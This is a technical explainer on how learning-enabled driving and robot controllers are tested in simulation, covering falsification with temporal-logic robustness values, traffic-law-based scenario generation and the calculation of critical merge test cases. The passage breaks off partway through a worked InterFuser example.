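# Testing neural-network controllers in autonomous systems: rule-based, coverage-based and random test generation

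## What is tested and how a test is run

In a learning-enabled controller, a trained neural network makes some or all of the steering, speed or movement decisions. Engineers build such controllers into cars, drones and legged robots. To test one, they put the machine into a situation, let the controller act and check the outcome. Most of this testing takes place in simulation. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that testers have the least control over the surroundings on public roads and the most in simulators. In a simulator, the tester chooses the map, the weather and the movements of every other vehicle, and can stage situations too dangerous for a real street.

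With a simulator, testers must still choose which situations to try. Even a single junction allows endless combinations of speeds and distances, and a test suite can include only a finite number of them. Researchers have proposed very different ways of choosing, from basing tests on traffic law to generating them at random.

### Three kinds of controller

The simplest controllers hold a speed or a distance. An adaptive cruise control reads the speed of its own car, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and outputs an acceleration. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 units each. A unit, or neuron, forms a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights. Researchers can sometimes prove mathematically that networks this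 small are safe. But according to Akinwande and colleagues, the best current provers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear physics of practical autonomous vehicles, so much of the safety checking still relies on testing.

Other controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) explain that a programmer writes a reward function, the system acts in an environment, and training adjusts its policy, the function that maps the current state to an action, to increase the expected future reward. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes two cruise-control policies trained this way, one with two layers of 64 units and one with four. Analysis of the larger one found regions of speed and distance in which its output broke the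 safety condition. The programmer may also be wrong about what the policy has learned. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a robot that appears to have learned to reach a goal square but has actually learned to reach a green square, a difference that shows only when the robot is tested with a goal of another colour.

End-to-end driving models are much larger. They take in raw sensor data and produce a path or the control signals themselves, whereas a modular design has separate components for perception, planning and control. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same tests to four such models. In one of them, MILE, the network outputs steering and acceleration directly. Another, InterFuser, combines camera images with lidar (laser range measurements) to compute a trajectory, the path that the car should follow over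 the next moments. A conventional safety module then adjusts the speed along that path to account for nearby vehicles, and a standard feedback formula turns the path into throttle, brake and steering commands. The word "controller" therefore often covers both learned and hand-written parts.

### One test, step by step

Li and colleagues tested InterFuser in CARLA, a driving simulator. The ego vehicle, which is the car whose controller is under test, had to merge from a side road onto a main road. A second car was approaching on the main road with the right of way, and a third was stopped further along it.

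Each run starts from a test case, which sets the starting state of the ego vehicle and the behaviour of everything around it. In one group of test cases, the ego vehicle starts 1.9 metres before the merge point at 4 metres per second, and the approaching car is 7.5 metres from that point. The approaching car has its own autopilot and can brake. Many other test methods instead surround the ego vehicle with scripted vehicles, which the test moves to force a particular situation. Papers usually call these vehicles NPCs, for "non-player characters".

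The simulator then uses the vehicles' current positions and speeds to generate the camera images and lidar scans that the ego vehicle's sensors would deliver. The controller turns these data into a command, which applies for a fixed time step. The simulator calculates how the vehicles move during that step, and the cycle repeats from their new positions and speeds.

The cycle forms a closed loop, because each command changes the data on which the controller bases the next one. Akinwande and colleagues write the loop for small controllers as

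x(t+1) = x(t) + [F(x(t)) + B·u(x(t)) + ε]·δ

where x is the state (speeds and gap, for a cruise control), F describes how the state changes without any command, u is the network's output, B describes how that output acts on the vehicle, ε is a disturbance and δ is the length of the time slice. A proof of safety has to cover every permitted starting state and every permitted disturbance. A simulated test follows a single trajectory.

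Testing the network alone on recorded images omits the feedback loop through which its commands affect what it sees next. A slightly late braking command may count as a negligible error on a recording, yet half a second later put the car in a position that never occurred in the training data. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue on similar grounds that a model's accuracy gives only limited evidence about the safety of the system around it.

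A scenario is the sequence of states a run produces, and an oracle is the check that decides whether the run passed. For the merge, Li and colleagues' oracle distinguishes a safe merge from a safe wait and classifies collisions by which car hit the other. It also detects a car that leaves its lane or stalls halfway. Many oracles check only for collisions, and a car that never starts moving passes most of them.

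When the approaching car was 7.5 metres away, InterFuser pulled out in front of it and left it too little room to brake. The researchers tried 13 positions of the stationary car, from 40 to 520 metres down the road, and ran each test case five times. Of these 65 runs, 64 ended in a collision. With the approaching car at 10 metres, all 65 runs ended in a safe merge, and at 5 metres InterFuser waited safely in 62 of 65. Most failures at this starting speed therefore occurred in a narrow range between the distances at which the controller waits and those at which it goes. A test suite that went straight from 5 metres to 10 would have recorded three collisions and missed the 64 at 7.5 metres.

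InterFuser could have avoided these collisions. At 4 metres per second it needs 1.9 metres to stop, which is exactly the distance it had. A calculation based on its braking and acceleration shows that it could also have merged safely. A test case is potentially safe when the ego vehicle has at least one safe response, given its braking and acceleration. In a critical test case it has few safe responses, and in the extreme case only one.

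The five repetitions were necessary because CARLA can deliver different sensor data for the same state. In one test case, where the ego vehicle started from a standstill, five runs produced four different verdicts, so a single pass close to the boundary is weak evidence.

Testers also need to know the operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system is meant to handle. A crash outside this domain is weak evidence about whether the controller works as intended. InterFuser's top speed was 5 metres per second (18 km/h), and Li and colleagues warn that speeds this low can hide design flaws that appear only when a car goes faster.

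### Why code coverage says little about a network

An established way to judge whether ordinary software has been tested enough is to measure code coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that the tests have run. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that goes wrong for only one input value. Random inputs will almost never hit that value, but a coverage report lists the branch that never ran, so a programmer can read its condition and write the missing test.

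A neural network has no such branches to list. Its code performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the camera shows, with no line for a car approaching from the left. Whether the vehicle yields depends on the weights, which are numbers that no programmer wrote. Pei and colleagues tested a range of networks, including several that steer cars. For most of them, a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code. Ten inputs ran all the code in every network, but pushed at most 34% of any network's neurons above the activation threshold the researchers had set.

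Structural coverage is also a problem when certifying neural networks for aircraft. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires structural coverage analysis for the more safety-critical functions, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give a network full coverage, and that nobody can trace an individual weight back to a requirement. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel applied the standard to a network that reads runway signs. They could meet its objectives for a version that only reads the signs out to a pilot, where a mistake has little effect on safety. For versions that brake or steer the aircraft, they found the coverage objectives problematic and had to look for substitutes.

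Code coverage is still useful for the hand-written parts of a controller, such as InterFuser's safety module. For the learned part, testers need another way to choose test cases and decide when to stop testing.

### Where test cases come from

Rule-based generation derives test cases from explicit statements of traffic laws, requirements or the vehicle's dynamics. Some requirements are written in a formal logic that a program can check. In the merge tests, for example, the researchers used InterFuser's braking and acceleration to calculate certain distances, then tested around those distances.

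Coverage-based generation measures the share of neurons activated, road situations visited or behaviours exercised by a test suite, and adds a new test case if it increases that share.

Random test generation chooses routes, positions and speeds by chance, without using the results of earlier runs. It takes little preparation, so it is the natural baseline for more elaborate methods.

A search for dangerous situations runs a test case, measures how close the run came to an accident (for instance, by the time left before a collision), and changes the test case to bring the next run closer. A genetic algorithm does this by combining the parameters of two test cases that nearly caused an accident, since the combination may be more dangerous than either.

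Many tools combine these ideas. DeepXplore, for instance, searches for inputs that both activate new neurons and make several networks give different answers.

### Three yardsticks

Completeness is the share of a stated model that a test suite exercises, so the figure is meaningless without the model. Li and colleagues model four traffic situations (a merge, a lane change, a crossing with a yield sign and a crossing with traffic lights) and vary the distances of one or two other vehicles in each. A suite can cover this whole model without including a pedestrian. Neuron coverage uses the network's own units as its model, so 90% neuron coverage is not comparable to 90% coverage of the traffic situations.

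Testing requires many simulations and human work. For the merge at 4 metres per second, the researchers ran a grid of about 160 test cases five times each, which makes about 800 simulations for one road layout, one starting speed and one controller. Papers report human work far less often than machine time. Somebody has to write the rules or define the situations. According to Li and colleagues in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulators such as CARLA often do not expose the information an oracle needs to determine right of way at a junction, so somebody has to extend the simulator first.

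The third measure is the number of distinct, real failures that a suite reveals. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of DoppelTest, a test generator that fills the road with copies of the autopilot under test. DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in an accident. Only four of the 52 were distinct; the other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that did not affect the ego vehicle's driving. A failure is real if the ego vehicle had a safe response available and was at fault. It is a false rejection to count a crash against a controller that could not have avoided it, for example because a scripted vehicle swerved into its path at the last moment.

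The opposite error, false acceptance, is counting a pass that the controller would have got without reacting at all. This can easily happen in the merge example. If both cars travel at the same constant speed and can collide only when both are within 5 metres of the merge point, a collision is possible only if their starting distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. In every other test case, a car that completely ignores the main road still merges without a collision.

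## Generating tests from written rules

A tester can use traffic law in three ways. For example, the rule that a driver joining a main road must give way to the traffic on it describes a situation the tester can rebuild in a simulator, with a side road meeting a main road and a car approaching. Traffic law also limits which test cases are valid. If the approaching car is on the wrong side of the road at three times the speed limit, a crash is weak evidence against the merging car. After the run, the rule can serve as the oracle. A car that pulls out and makes the other driver brake hard has failed to give way, even if the two cars don't collide.

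Few written rules both describe a situation to test and define exactly what counts as a violation. "Keep at least 2 metres from the vehicle ahead" provides a precise oracle, but it doesn't specify a junction, weather or traffic from which to build a test. Rules in driving handbooks often describe the situation in detail, but readers must use common sense to judge, for example, how long a car may hesitate before it breaks the rule.

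### A requirement as a number

A program can check a requirement only if its meaning is exact. Many researchers who test controllers therefore write requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. It combines comparisons such as "distance ≥ 2" with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators for time, chiefly "always", "eventually" and "until". A time operator can carry limits, such as "within 2 seconds". The requirement "always keep at least 2 metres' distance" becomes

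□ (d ≥ 2)

where d is the distance and the box means "always".

An ordinary check of this formula gives true or false. The robustness value gives more: a number for how far the run was from breaking the requirement, negative if it did break it. At a single moment the margin is d − 2. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the whole run, because one bad moment is enough to break the requirement:

robustness = minimum over time of (d(t) − 2)

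If the distance at three successive moments is 12, 7 and 3.5 metres, the margins are 10, 5 and 1.5, and the robustness value is 1.5. If the last distance were 1.2 metres instead, the value would be −0.8.

The other operators work similarly. "Eventually" takes the largest value, since the condition only has to hold once. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. A program can nest these steps to reduce even a long requirement, such as "whenever the car strays from its lane, it returns within 20 time steps", to one number.

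*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) explains that the robustness value also provides a small guarantee. If a run has a robustness value of 1.5, any other run whose distances differ from the first run's by less than 1.5 metres at every moment also meets the requirement. However, the guarantee applies to runs, while a tester chooses test cases, and two similar test cases can lead to very different runs, as InterFuser's merges showed.

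### Searching for a negative value

Falsification is the search for an input that drives the robustness value below zero. Tuncali and colleagues treat it as a minimisation problem, looking for the run with the lowest value among all those the system can produce. Any run with a value below zero is a counterexample, which an engineer can replay to see what went wrong. No algorithm can prove in general that every possible run meets the requirement, so a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that the system is free of them.

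The researchers illustrate the method with two cars in one lane. The ego vehicle follows the other car using adaptive cruise control. The test controls the car in front, choosing its acceleration (between −1 and 1) and one of two driving modes at 201 points in time. The distance between the cars must stay above zero from time 5 onwards. For one choice of inputs, the robustness value is −1.08, and the worst moment is at time 5.24. To show the surface that the search explores, the researchers fix the starting positions and the driving mode and describe the acceleration by two numbers, its value at the start and at the end. They plot the robustness value over these two numbers, and every point below zero is a failed test.

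The same notation can express many requirements besides avoiding a crash. Tuncali and colleagues wrote five requirements for a driving system, and only one simply forbids collisions. Two concern the sensors, which must detect a visible object within a set time and must not misjudge its position badly for long. Another forbids a collision shortly after a sensor has missed or misplaced a visible object. A run that breaks this requirement does not prove that the sensor caused the crash, but it gives engineers a possible cause to investigate. The last requirement is for comfort and forbids the car to brake hard for long when no collision is in prospect, or to repeatedly press and release the brake.

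A rule that bans all collisions is too strict for this kind of search. If the test can move the other vehicles freely, the search will steer them into the ego vehicle, and at high enough speed they will hit it whatever its controller does. Counting such a crash as a failure would wrongly reject the controller. Tuncali and colleagues suggest banning only collisions with stationary objects, or adding assumptions about when the ego vehicle should be able to avoid a collision. Testers can calculate these assumptions from the vehicles' braking and acceleration.

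### Falsifying neural controllers on and off the road

Falsification doesn't need access to a controller's internals, so it works on a neural network as it does on any other program. But it requires a lot of computation, because one search can take thousands of simulated runs, and each run calls the network hundreds of times.

In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, on a small network that steers a car along a road. The tool spent 79% of its running time computing the network's outputs. The requirement had four conditions: the car's heading had to stay within 90 degrees of the road's direction on either side, and the car had to stay within 2 metres of the centreline on either side. In 50 attempts, PSY-TaLiRo found violations of only the two heading conditions. When a requirement joins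 several conditions with "and", a search tends to keep finding violations of whichever condition is easiest to break.

Their own tool, Synthify, changes both things. It first fits a simple linear formula to the network's behaviour. For the steering network, the formula is

steering = 0.207 · heading − 0.313 · offset − 0.272

where the offset is the distance from the centreline. The search then runs with this formula in place of the network. When it finds a violation, Synthify repeats the test with the real network and reports the violation only if the network fails too. Otherwise it adjusts the formula and continues. To spread the search over the whole requirement, Synthify aims at one condition at a time. It picks the condition at random 90% of the time, and otherwise takes the one with the lowest robustness value so far.

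Shi and colleagues compared the two tools on eight simulated systems. Among them were a quadcopter that had to keep two of its rotation angles below 90 degrees, a pendulum that had to stay upright, and a cart that had to balance a pole without moving too far or too fast. All eight controllers were trained with reinforcement learning and had between 440 and 1,200 neurons. Each tool got 10 minutes in one experiment and 50 attempts in another, in which Synthify found a violation in every attempt on every system.

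| System | Attempts in which PSY-TaLiRo found a violation | Violations in 10 minutes (PSY-TaLiRo / Synthify) | Share of conditions broken (PSY-TaLiRo / Synthify) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 99.8% | 99.8 / 561.1 | 50% / 98.6% |
| Pendulum | 0% | 0 / 23.9 | 0% / 25% |
| Quadcopter | 99.0% | 82.4 / 177.1 | 75% / 100% |
| Steering | 96.2% | 59.9 / 150.9 | 50% / 100% |
| Lane keeping | 0% | 0 / 159.3 | 0% / 90% |
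| Platoon of 4 cars | 42.0% | 5.7 / 626.6 | 7.1% / 76.4% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 0% | 0 / 472.0 | 0% / 81.0% |
| Oscillator | 99.0% | 90.1 / 470.7 | 100% / 100% |

A search that finds no violations does not prove that there are none. PSY-TaLiRo found none in the pendulum, the lane-keeping system or the longer platoon (the zeros in the table), but Synthify found violations in all three within minutes.

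The formula accounts for most of the gain in speed. Without it, Synthify's average time for 50 attempts rose from 97 to 781 seconds, and the share of successful attempts fell to 52%. The formula's output differed from the network's by 19% of the output range on average, yet only about two violations per system turned out to be false alarms. But a search on a linear formula finds the failures that the formula and the network share. If the network behaves strangely in one small region where the formula does not, nothing directs the search there.

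The perfect success rate covers only eight systems from a collection of 15. Shi and colleagues left out the other seven because their controllers had never broken a requirement in earlier experiments, so the figures show how quickly the tools find failures in controllers already known to fail. The researchers also chose the 90% setting by trying different values on the same eight systems. Always aiming at the condition closest to failure broke 60% of the conditions on average, choosing at random broke 83%, and the chosen mixture broke 93%, so most of the gain came from not always aiming at the closest one.

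The hundreds of violations in the table come from a smaller number of faults. If each condition in a requirement counts as one kind of failure, the quadcopter's 177 violations are of at most four kinds, because its requirement has four conditions. The method is also limited to controllers that take a handful of numbers as input, which excludes the end-to-end driving models. Shi and colleagues name camera images as the main obstacle, because a linear formula would need a coefficient for each of a very large number of inputs.

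### From the driving handbook to the simulator

All of this work relied on roads and traffic that somebody had already built. Building them takes a lot of labour, since a tester needs about 260 lines in a common scenario language to describe one car cutting into another's lane. *TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to build the road and traffic from the text of a traffic rule.

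The tool first turns the rule into a short formal description with four parts. The environment covers the weather and the time of day. The road network covers the road's type, markings and signs. The actors are the ego vehicle and any others, each with a type, a behaviour and a position relative to something else, such as "behind the intersection". The oracle is what the ego vehicle must do, both in speed ("yield", "decelerate") and in steering ("keep lane"). For example, a driver on a street that ends at a junction must yield to traffic on the through street. The description of this rule would contain an intersection, an ego vehicle approaching it, a second car on the through street, and "yield" as the oracle.

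The language model, GPT-4, produces this description in three steps. It first writes a draft from a prompt containing the format definition, lists of permitted words, one worked example and the new rule. Given a second prompt, it checks the draft against the rule and corrects any mismatch. The third step replaces the model's wording with the nearest term on the list, for instance "go straight" with "go forward", and keeps the original where no listed term fits.

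A conventional program then builds the simulator script. Some entries translate directly. For example, "foggy" sets the fog density to 0.5. To choose positions, the program collects all the routes on the map and keeps those with the right road type, markings and signs. Among these it looks for a route that fits the ego vehicle's behaviour, and then for nearby routes that fit the other actors. If the map has no suitable combination, the program reports that it cannot build the test there. The ego vehicle starts one stretch of road earlier so it reaches the junction at a steady speed.

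Deng and colleagues took 98 rules from the Texas driver handbook and wrote a reference description of each by hand. After the first step, 71 of GPT-4's descriptions were entirely correct. The self-check raised this only to 73, while replacing terms with ones from a fixed vocabulary raised it to 90. Some of the remaining errors mixed up what a car is doing with what the rule requires it to do. This is serious in a test generator because the first defines the test situation and the second defines the oracle.

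TARGET lost more rules to the simulator than to the language model. Even after the researchers added traffic signs and railway tracks to its maps, the CARLA simulator could stage only 54 of the 98 rules. From these, TARGET built 217 test cases on eight maps, and 90% of them ran without a technical error. Students then watched videos of 75 test cases and compared them with the rules. For 50 of these, no student chose either of the two ratings for a mismatch. Some of the mismatches arose because the map data listed most broken lane lines as solid.

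Four driving systems ran the 217 test cases. TARGET checks for breaches of the rule, collisions and failure to arrive within 60 seconds, and the results show why all three checks are needed.

| System | Collisions | Timeouts | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | 2 | 70 | 69 |
| Auto | 14 | 45 | 104 |
| MMFN | 70 | 23 | 119 |
| Autoware | 112 | 27 | 95 |

LAV, an end-to-end driving model, has the best record on rules and collisions, but the recordings show that it often slows down or stops at a junction when nobody is in the way. Because a stationary car always gives way, many of these runs would have been false acceptances if the rule had been the only oracle. Auto, by contrast, has few collisions because it gets the true positions of all objects from the simulator, while the other three have to perceive them.

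A later version, by Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), ran 284 test cases on seven driving systems in three simulators and recorded 610 violations, collisions and timeouts. The systems' developers confirmed two of the problems. The other findings may also be real, since developers do not answer every report, but many will be repeats, so there are fewer than 610 distinct faults.

TARGET also does not vary the positions in a test to search for a failure. The rule about giving way specifies a junction and an approaching car but no distance, and TARGET fills in one set of positions for each suitable stretch of map. In the merge tests, InterFuser waits when the other car is at 5 metres and crashes when it is at 7.5 metres, so it is a matter of luck whether a test built this way would expose the crash.

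### Counting the ways to break a law

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) starts from laws that people have translated by hand and searches for test cases that break them. Its main idea is that one law can be broken in several ways and a good test suite should try them all.

Chinese law, for example, lets vehicles continue on a yellow light if they have already crossed the stop line. In LawBreaker's version, a car that has reached the line when the light is yellow must be moving within 2 time steps, and a car that still has room to stop must do so within 3. Sun and colleagues found violations of both requirements. In one test case, the car reached the line, hesitated, and crossed the junction on red. In another, it had enough room to stop but rushed through and caused an accident. A search that stopped at the first violation would have found only one of these faults.

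LawBreaker works out the list of possible violations from the formula itself. Suppose a law has the form "always, if a or b, then c", where a is a pedestrian ahead, b is an ambulance ahead and c is that the car stops. There are two ways to break it:

- at some moment, a is true and c is false;
- at some moment, b is true and c is false.

The rules for building this list follow the structure of the formula. A run breaks "x and y" if it breaks either part, so the list includes the entries for x and the entries for y separately. A run breaks "x or y" only if it breaks both parts, so every entry for x is combined with every entry for y.

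The search begins with random test cases. After each run, LawBreaker computes a robustness value for every entry still on the list. Each entry describes a violation, so the sign is reversed from before. The value rises as the run comes closer to breaking the law, and a value of zero or above means the violation has happened. For example, if the law requires the car to stay below 80 km/h and it peaks at 85, the value is 5. When a violation happens, LawBreaker saves the test case and removes the entry from the list. For each remaining entry, it keeps the test case that came closest to a violation, and it changes and recombines these test cases to make the next batch.

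The share of entries crossed off measures completeness relative to the law as somebody has written it down. Even a perfect search may not reach 100%, because a controller may never commit some of the violations. Crossing entries off also keeps the search from repeating the same failure, the problem that left DoppelTest with four distinct accidents among 52.

Sun and colleagues found 60 rules in the Chinese road traffic regulations that apply to a self-driving car. They could write 57 of them in their notation, but the other three were too vague, including one that tells drivers to obey ferry staff. They could test only 24 of the 57, mostly because of the simulator's limitations. Its maps had no railway crossings, for example. They could not test any of the 12 motorway rules.

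Vagueness is a bigger problem in the rules that were translated into the notation. The law on flashing yellow lights requires drivers to pass "after confirming safety", and the law on ordinary yellow lights sets no time limit for moving off. The researchers had to interpret the first and choose a limit for the second, and users can change both. A car that moves off after 2.5 time steps breaks the law under the researchers' limit but complies under a slightly longer one. Some of the violations such a test suite reports therefore depend on where the threshold is set.

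The researchers tested Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It broke 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the test cases led to accidents. Apollo's perception software was still under development, so the researchers followed Baidu's recommendation and gave the system the true positions of surrounding objects. The results therefore cover Apollo's driving decisions, but not any neural network that would have had to find those objects in sensor data.

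### Testing several laws at once

LawBreaker needs a person to translate every law, while TARGET translates automatically but does not search. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SLaFE, a tool that combines automatic translation with search. SLaFE treats a violation as entering a forbidden area under certain conditions, such as entering a crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it. Different laws often concern the same area. For example, crossing a stop line on yellow differs from crossing it on red only in the colour of the light, so a test case that nearly breaks one law is a good starting point for breaking the other.

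A language model, GPT-4o-mini, first describes the moment of the violation, and further prompts turn the description into five fields, including the location and the required state of other road users. The search scores each test case by

score = (reachable area that is forbidden) / (all reachable area)

where the reachable area is the space the car can still drive into, given its current motion. SLaFE raises the score by placing vehicles in the permitted area and by clearing obstacles from the path to the forbidden one. When a test case scores well on a related law, that law's search takes it over.

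Liu and colleagues tested Apollo against three Chinese and seven American rules, with a three-hour limit for each method. SLaFE produced violations of all ten rules, taking an average of 5.1 minutes per rule. VioHawk, an earlier tool that also steers cars towards forbidden areas, produced violations of nine, averaging 9.0 minutes each. LawBreaker produced violations of two. AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz, which search for collisions or basic driving errors, produced none, so searching for crashes is a poor way to find illegal driving.

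The way Liu and colleagues measure time somewhat favours SLaFE. SLaFE works on all the laws together, so they count its time for each law from the moment it found a violation of the previous one, by which point it had already collected useful test cases. A fairer comparison is with a version of SLaFE that handles each law separately, without sharing test cases. That version found violations of nine laws instead of ten and needed an average of 11.7 simulations per law instead of 5.5.

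A more serious concern is that the score reaches its maximum of 1 when everything within the car's reach is forbidden, which leaves the car no lawful way to go. A search that keeps raising the score therefore moves towards test cases that no controller could pass. Some of the violations counted in the results may be false rejections, because the results don't show whether the car still had a lawful alternative.

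The accuracy of automatic translation also depended on how the researchers divided the work. With a single prompt, the model filled in the fields correctly for seven of the ten laws. When the researchers added the intermediate description but still asked for all the fields at once, it got three right. It got all ten right only when each field had a separate prompt. Where a law does not specify the state of other road users, the model fills one in anyway, and reviewers found that it sometimes added irrelevant objects or wrong states. Ten laws are too few to tell how often such errors would occur across a whole traffic code.

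### Hazards that no rule mentions

Lawmakers wrote traffic rules for human drivers and had no reason to cover mistakes that only a neural network makes. Tuncali and colleagues describe such a mistake in a network that detects cars and pedestrians in camera images. Shown a white car and a pedestrian in white trousers, the network detected the pedestrian but missed the car. When the researchers substituted a different model of white car and changed nothing else, the network detected the car but missed the pedestrian.

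No driving handbook mentions trouser colour, so nothing would lead TARGET or SLaFE to vary it. Falsification does not help much either, because it relies on small adjustments, and one car model cannot be gradually adjusted into another. For choices like these, Tuncali and colleagues use a covering array, a short list of test cases that includes, for example, every combination of values for any two properties at least once. They then run falsification on the quantities that vary smoothly, such as speeds and positions.

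A written requirement is still useful here as an oracle. The requirement that the sensors detect every visible object within a set time would reveal the missed pedestrian if a test case included that car and those trousers.

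## Computing the hardest test a controller should still pass

The give-way rule specifies no distances, so a tester has to choose them. If the car on the main road starts 200 metres away, the ego vehicle can merge without reacting to it. If both cars start too close to the merge to stop, a crash is not evidence against the controller. The hardest test case that a controller should still pass lies between these extremes. Li, Sifakis and colleagues calculate it from the vehicle's braking and acceleration in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024). In later papers, they call the method critical configuration testing.

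### A few local conflicts instead of a whole city

Nobody can calculate the hardest version of an entire city drive with hundreds of vehicles. But road networks repeat a limited number of patterns, such as merges, lane changes and junctions, and the pattern determines which traffic rules apply. A driver can react only to vehicles within view. Traffic law limits each driver's responsibility, mainly to not hitting the vehicle ahead and giving way to vehicles with priority.

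Li and colleagues conclude that a test needs at most three vehicles: the ego vehicle, an arriving vehicle on a road or lane that meets the ego vehicle's route, and a front vehicle further along that route. Overtaking needs no separate model because it consists of merging into the next lane and merging back. Where something blocks the view, the method assumes that a vehicle is approaching at the speed limit just out of sight.

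*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Li and colleagues, cites a proof that a vehicle which handles every such conflict safely also completes the whole route safely. The proof assumes that only the nearest vehicles matter, which can fail for a neural network because it receives the whole camera image. In one example, LMDrive, a driving model built around a large language model, merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added another car 10 metres behind that one, which did not make the merge any harder, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

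### What makes one test harder than another

To find the hardest test, the researchers need an exact way to compare two tests. They compare the safe responses, where a response is the whole sequence of positions and speeds that the ego vehicle goes through. Test case A is at least as critical as test case B if every response that is safe in A is also safe in B:

safe responses in A ⊆ safe responses in B

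Suppose the arriving vehicle starts 20 metres away in A and 30 metres away in B, and everything else is the same. Any merge that is safe at 20 metres is also safe at 30, but some slower merges are safe only at 30, so A is more critical. If A has the closer arriving vehicle but B has the closer front vehicle, each may allow a response that the other rules out, in which case neither is more critical.

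This definition also settles how the other two vehicles should behave in the hardest test. The arriving vehicle leaves the ego vehicle the least time if it drives at the speed limit throughout, and the front vehicle leaves the least room if it stands still. A response that is safe against these two is also safe against a slower arriving vehicle and a moving front vehicle that start from the same places. The calculation can therefore ignore all the ways in which the other vehicles might speed up or slow down. Once the tester has chosen the road and its speed limit L, four numbers describe a test case:

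- s, the ego vehicle's distance from the merge point;
- v, its speed;
- a, the arriving vehicle's distance from the merge point (the gap);
- f, the front vehicle's distance beyond the merge point.

An arriving vehicle that broke the speed limit would make the test even harder, but the method excludes this case because a driver who gives way correctly can still misjudge a car going far too fast.

### Measuring what the vehicle can do

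Three functions describe the vehicle's abilities:

- B(v) is the distance it needs to brake from speed v to a stop;
- AT(v, x) is the time it needs to cover distance x while accelerating from speed v;
- AV(v, x) is the speed it has reached at the end of that distance.

Li and colleagues can calculate the functions for many conventional autopilots from the explicit acceleration and braking rates in their code. An end-to-end network has no such rates, so in their January 2025 tests of neural autopilots they measured its driving instead. To find B(v), they started the car at speed v with a stationary obstacle ahead, and moved the obstacle further away in each run until the car stopped without hitting it. For the other two functions, they let the car accelerate on an empty road and recorded its time and speed after each distance.

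InterFuser, for example, needs 1.9 metres to stop from a speed of 4 metres per second and 2.3 metres from 5 metres per second. Accelerating from 4 metres per second, it covers 1 metre in 0.2 seconds and 2 metres in 0.4 seconds. MILE, whose network controls the brakes directly, needs 2.4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second.

The test's difficulty depends on the controller, because the controller drives during these measurements. A controller that brakes late has a longer measured braking distance, so its tests start further from the merge. Passing them means that the controller makes decisions that match its own abilities, but it may still drive poorly.

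Using a single braking distance for each speed can also be too simple. Apollo, for example, needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. When it has slowed to 15 metres per second during that stop, it needs only another 20.4 metres. But if it starts braking at 15 metres per second, it needs 31.7 metres, because its braking rate depends on how long it has already been braking. B(v) is therefore correct only for a vehicle that starts to brake at speed v.

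### When waiting is safe and when going is safe

At a merge, the ego vehicle can stop and let the arriving vehicle pass, or it can go first. Waiting is safe if the ego vehicle can stop before the merge point:

B(v) ≤ s

Going first is safe if neither of the other vehicles then causes a collision. The ego vehicle takes AT(v, s) seconds to reach the merge point at full acceleration. In that time the arriving vehicle covers L · AT(v, s) metres, so its remaining distance is

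a − L · AT(v, s)

The ego vehicle is now in its lane. To be sure of avoiding a collision, the arriving vehicle must be able to stop within the remaining distance, which therefore has to be at least B(L). Rearranging gives the condition for the gap:

B(L) + L · AT(v, s) ≤ a

The ego vehicle reaches the merge point at speed AV(v, s) and must still be able to stop behind the front vehicle:

B(AV(v, s)) ≤ f

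The smallest a and f that meet these conditions define the hardest test case in which the ego vehicle can still go first. With a smaller gap, waiting is the only safe response.

The researchers usually start the ego vehicle at s = B(v), the last point from which it can still stop. At the smallest gap, the controller must immediately choose between full braking and full acceleration. Because the vehicle can always stop, at least in theory, the controller could have avoided pulling out into a collision at any gap. This protects the method against the false rejections that arise when a search steers other vehicles into the ego vehicle.

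### Two versions of the merge condition

Li and colleagues have published the gap condition in two forms. The one above appears in the 2024 paper and in the January 2025 tests. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, from July 2025, Li and colleagues write it without the arriving vehicle's braking distance:

L · AT(v, s) ≤ a

The July version only requires the ego vehicle to reach the merge point no later than the arriving vehicle, so at the smallest gap it allows, both get there at the same moment. That may be enough where two routes cross and the vehicles then go separate ways. After a merge, however, they share a lane, and the arriving vehicle is right behind a car that may be slower.

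The longer version is therefore the right one for merges. A tester who relied on the July version would call a controller overcautious for refusing a gap that leads directly to a crash, although the ego vehicle could still avoid a collision by waiting.

### The InterFuser merge in numbers

In the merge tests described earlier, InterFuser starts 1.9 metres before the merge point at 4 metres per second. InterFuser also drives the arriving car, so L is its top speed of 5 metres per second. The calculation for the January version runs as follows:

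- InterFuser can wait, because B(4) = 1.9 metres, exactly the distance it has.
- If it goes, it needs about 0.38 seconds to cover the 1.9 metres.
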